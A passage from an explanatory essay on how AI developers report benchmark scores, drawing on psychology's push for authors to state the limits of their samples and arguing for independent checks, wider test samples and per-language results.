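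Competition is a bigger obstacle, because a company that publishes the careful sentence about Tern 4 has to compete with one that writes "expert-level". Simons and colleagues recognised the same difficulty in psychology, where broad claims are easier to publish. They wanted journals to require a statement from every author, so that none would lose out by being honest. Product launches have no editor to impose such a rule, but large customers could demand the form before signing a contract, and leaderboard operators could refuse to list a score without one.

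Journalists could also ask for the disclosure. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the evaluation cards, has written a guide that tells reporters to check whether a score came from the developer or from someone independent. Reporters will often be unable to compare the two, since 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database had results from only one of them. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, about half of the comparisons differed by more than the database's 5% threshold. Some of those differences will be due to chance.

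Instead of disclosing that a sample is narrow, researchers can widen it, which is often much easier for an AI company than for a psychologist. Translating 300 pension questions into Polish and paying Polish-speaking advisers to mark the answers would cost very little compared with developing a model. If many of its users speak Polish, the company should run that test rather than disclose that it hasn't. Disclosure is more useful when the missing evidence is slow and costly to collect, such as whether savers who use the model end up with better pensions.

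Even a study with a wide sample should describe that sample. Replication Index reanalysed 214 results from studies of mindfulness therapy in many countries and found an average benefit of 0.47 standard deviations. But the true effect in another such study could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to more than 1 standard deviation. Most of the studies with the strongest evidence came from Iran and China, so the average may be too high for Western patients and too low for Iranian and Chinese ones. The studies also differed in the disorders and therapies they covered, so culture may not explain the difference between countries.

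An average over many languages can mislead in the same way. A model that scores 95% on nine widely used languages and 45% on Wolof has an average of 90%, which poorly describes what a Wolof speaker will experience. If the company publishes the score for each language, readers can look up their own language.
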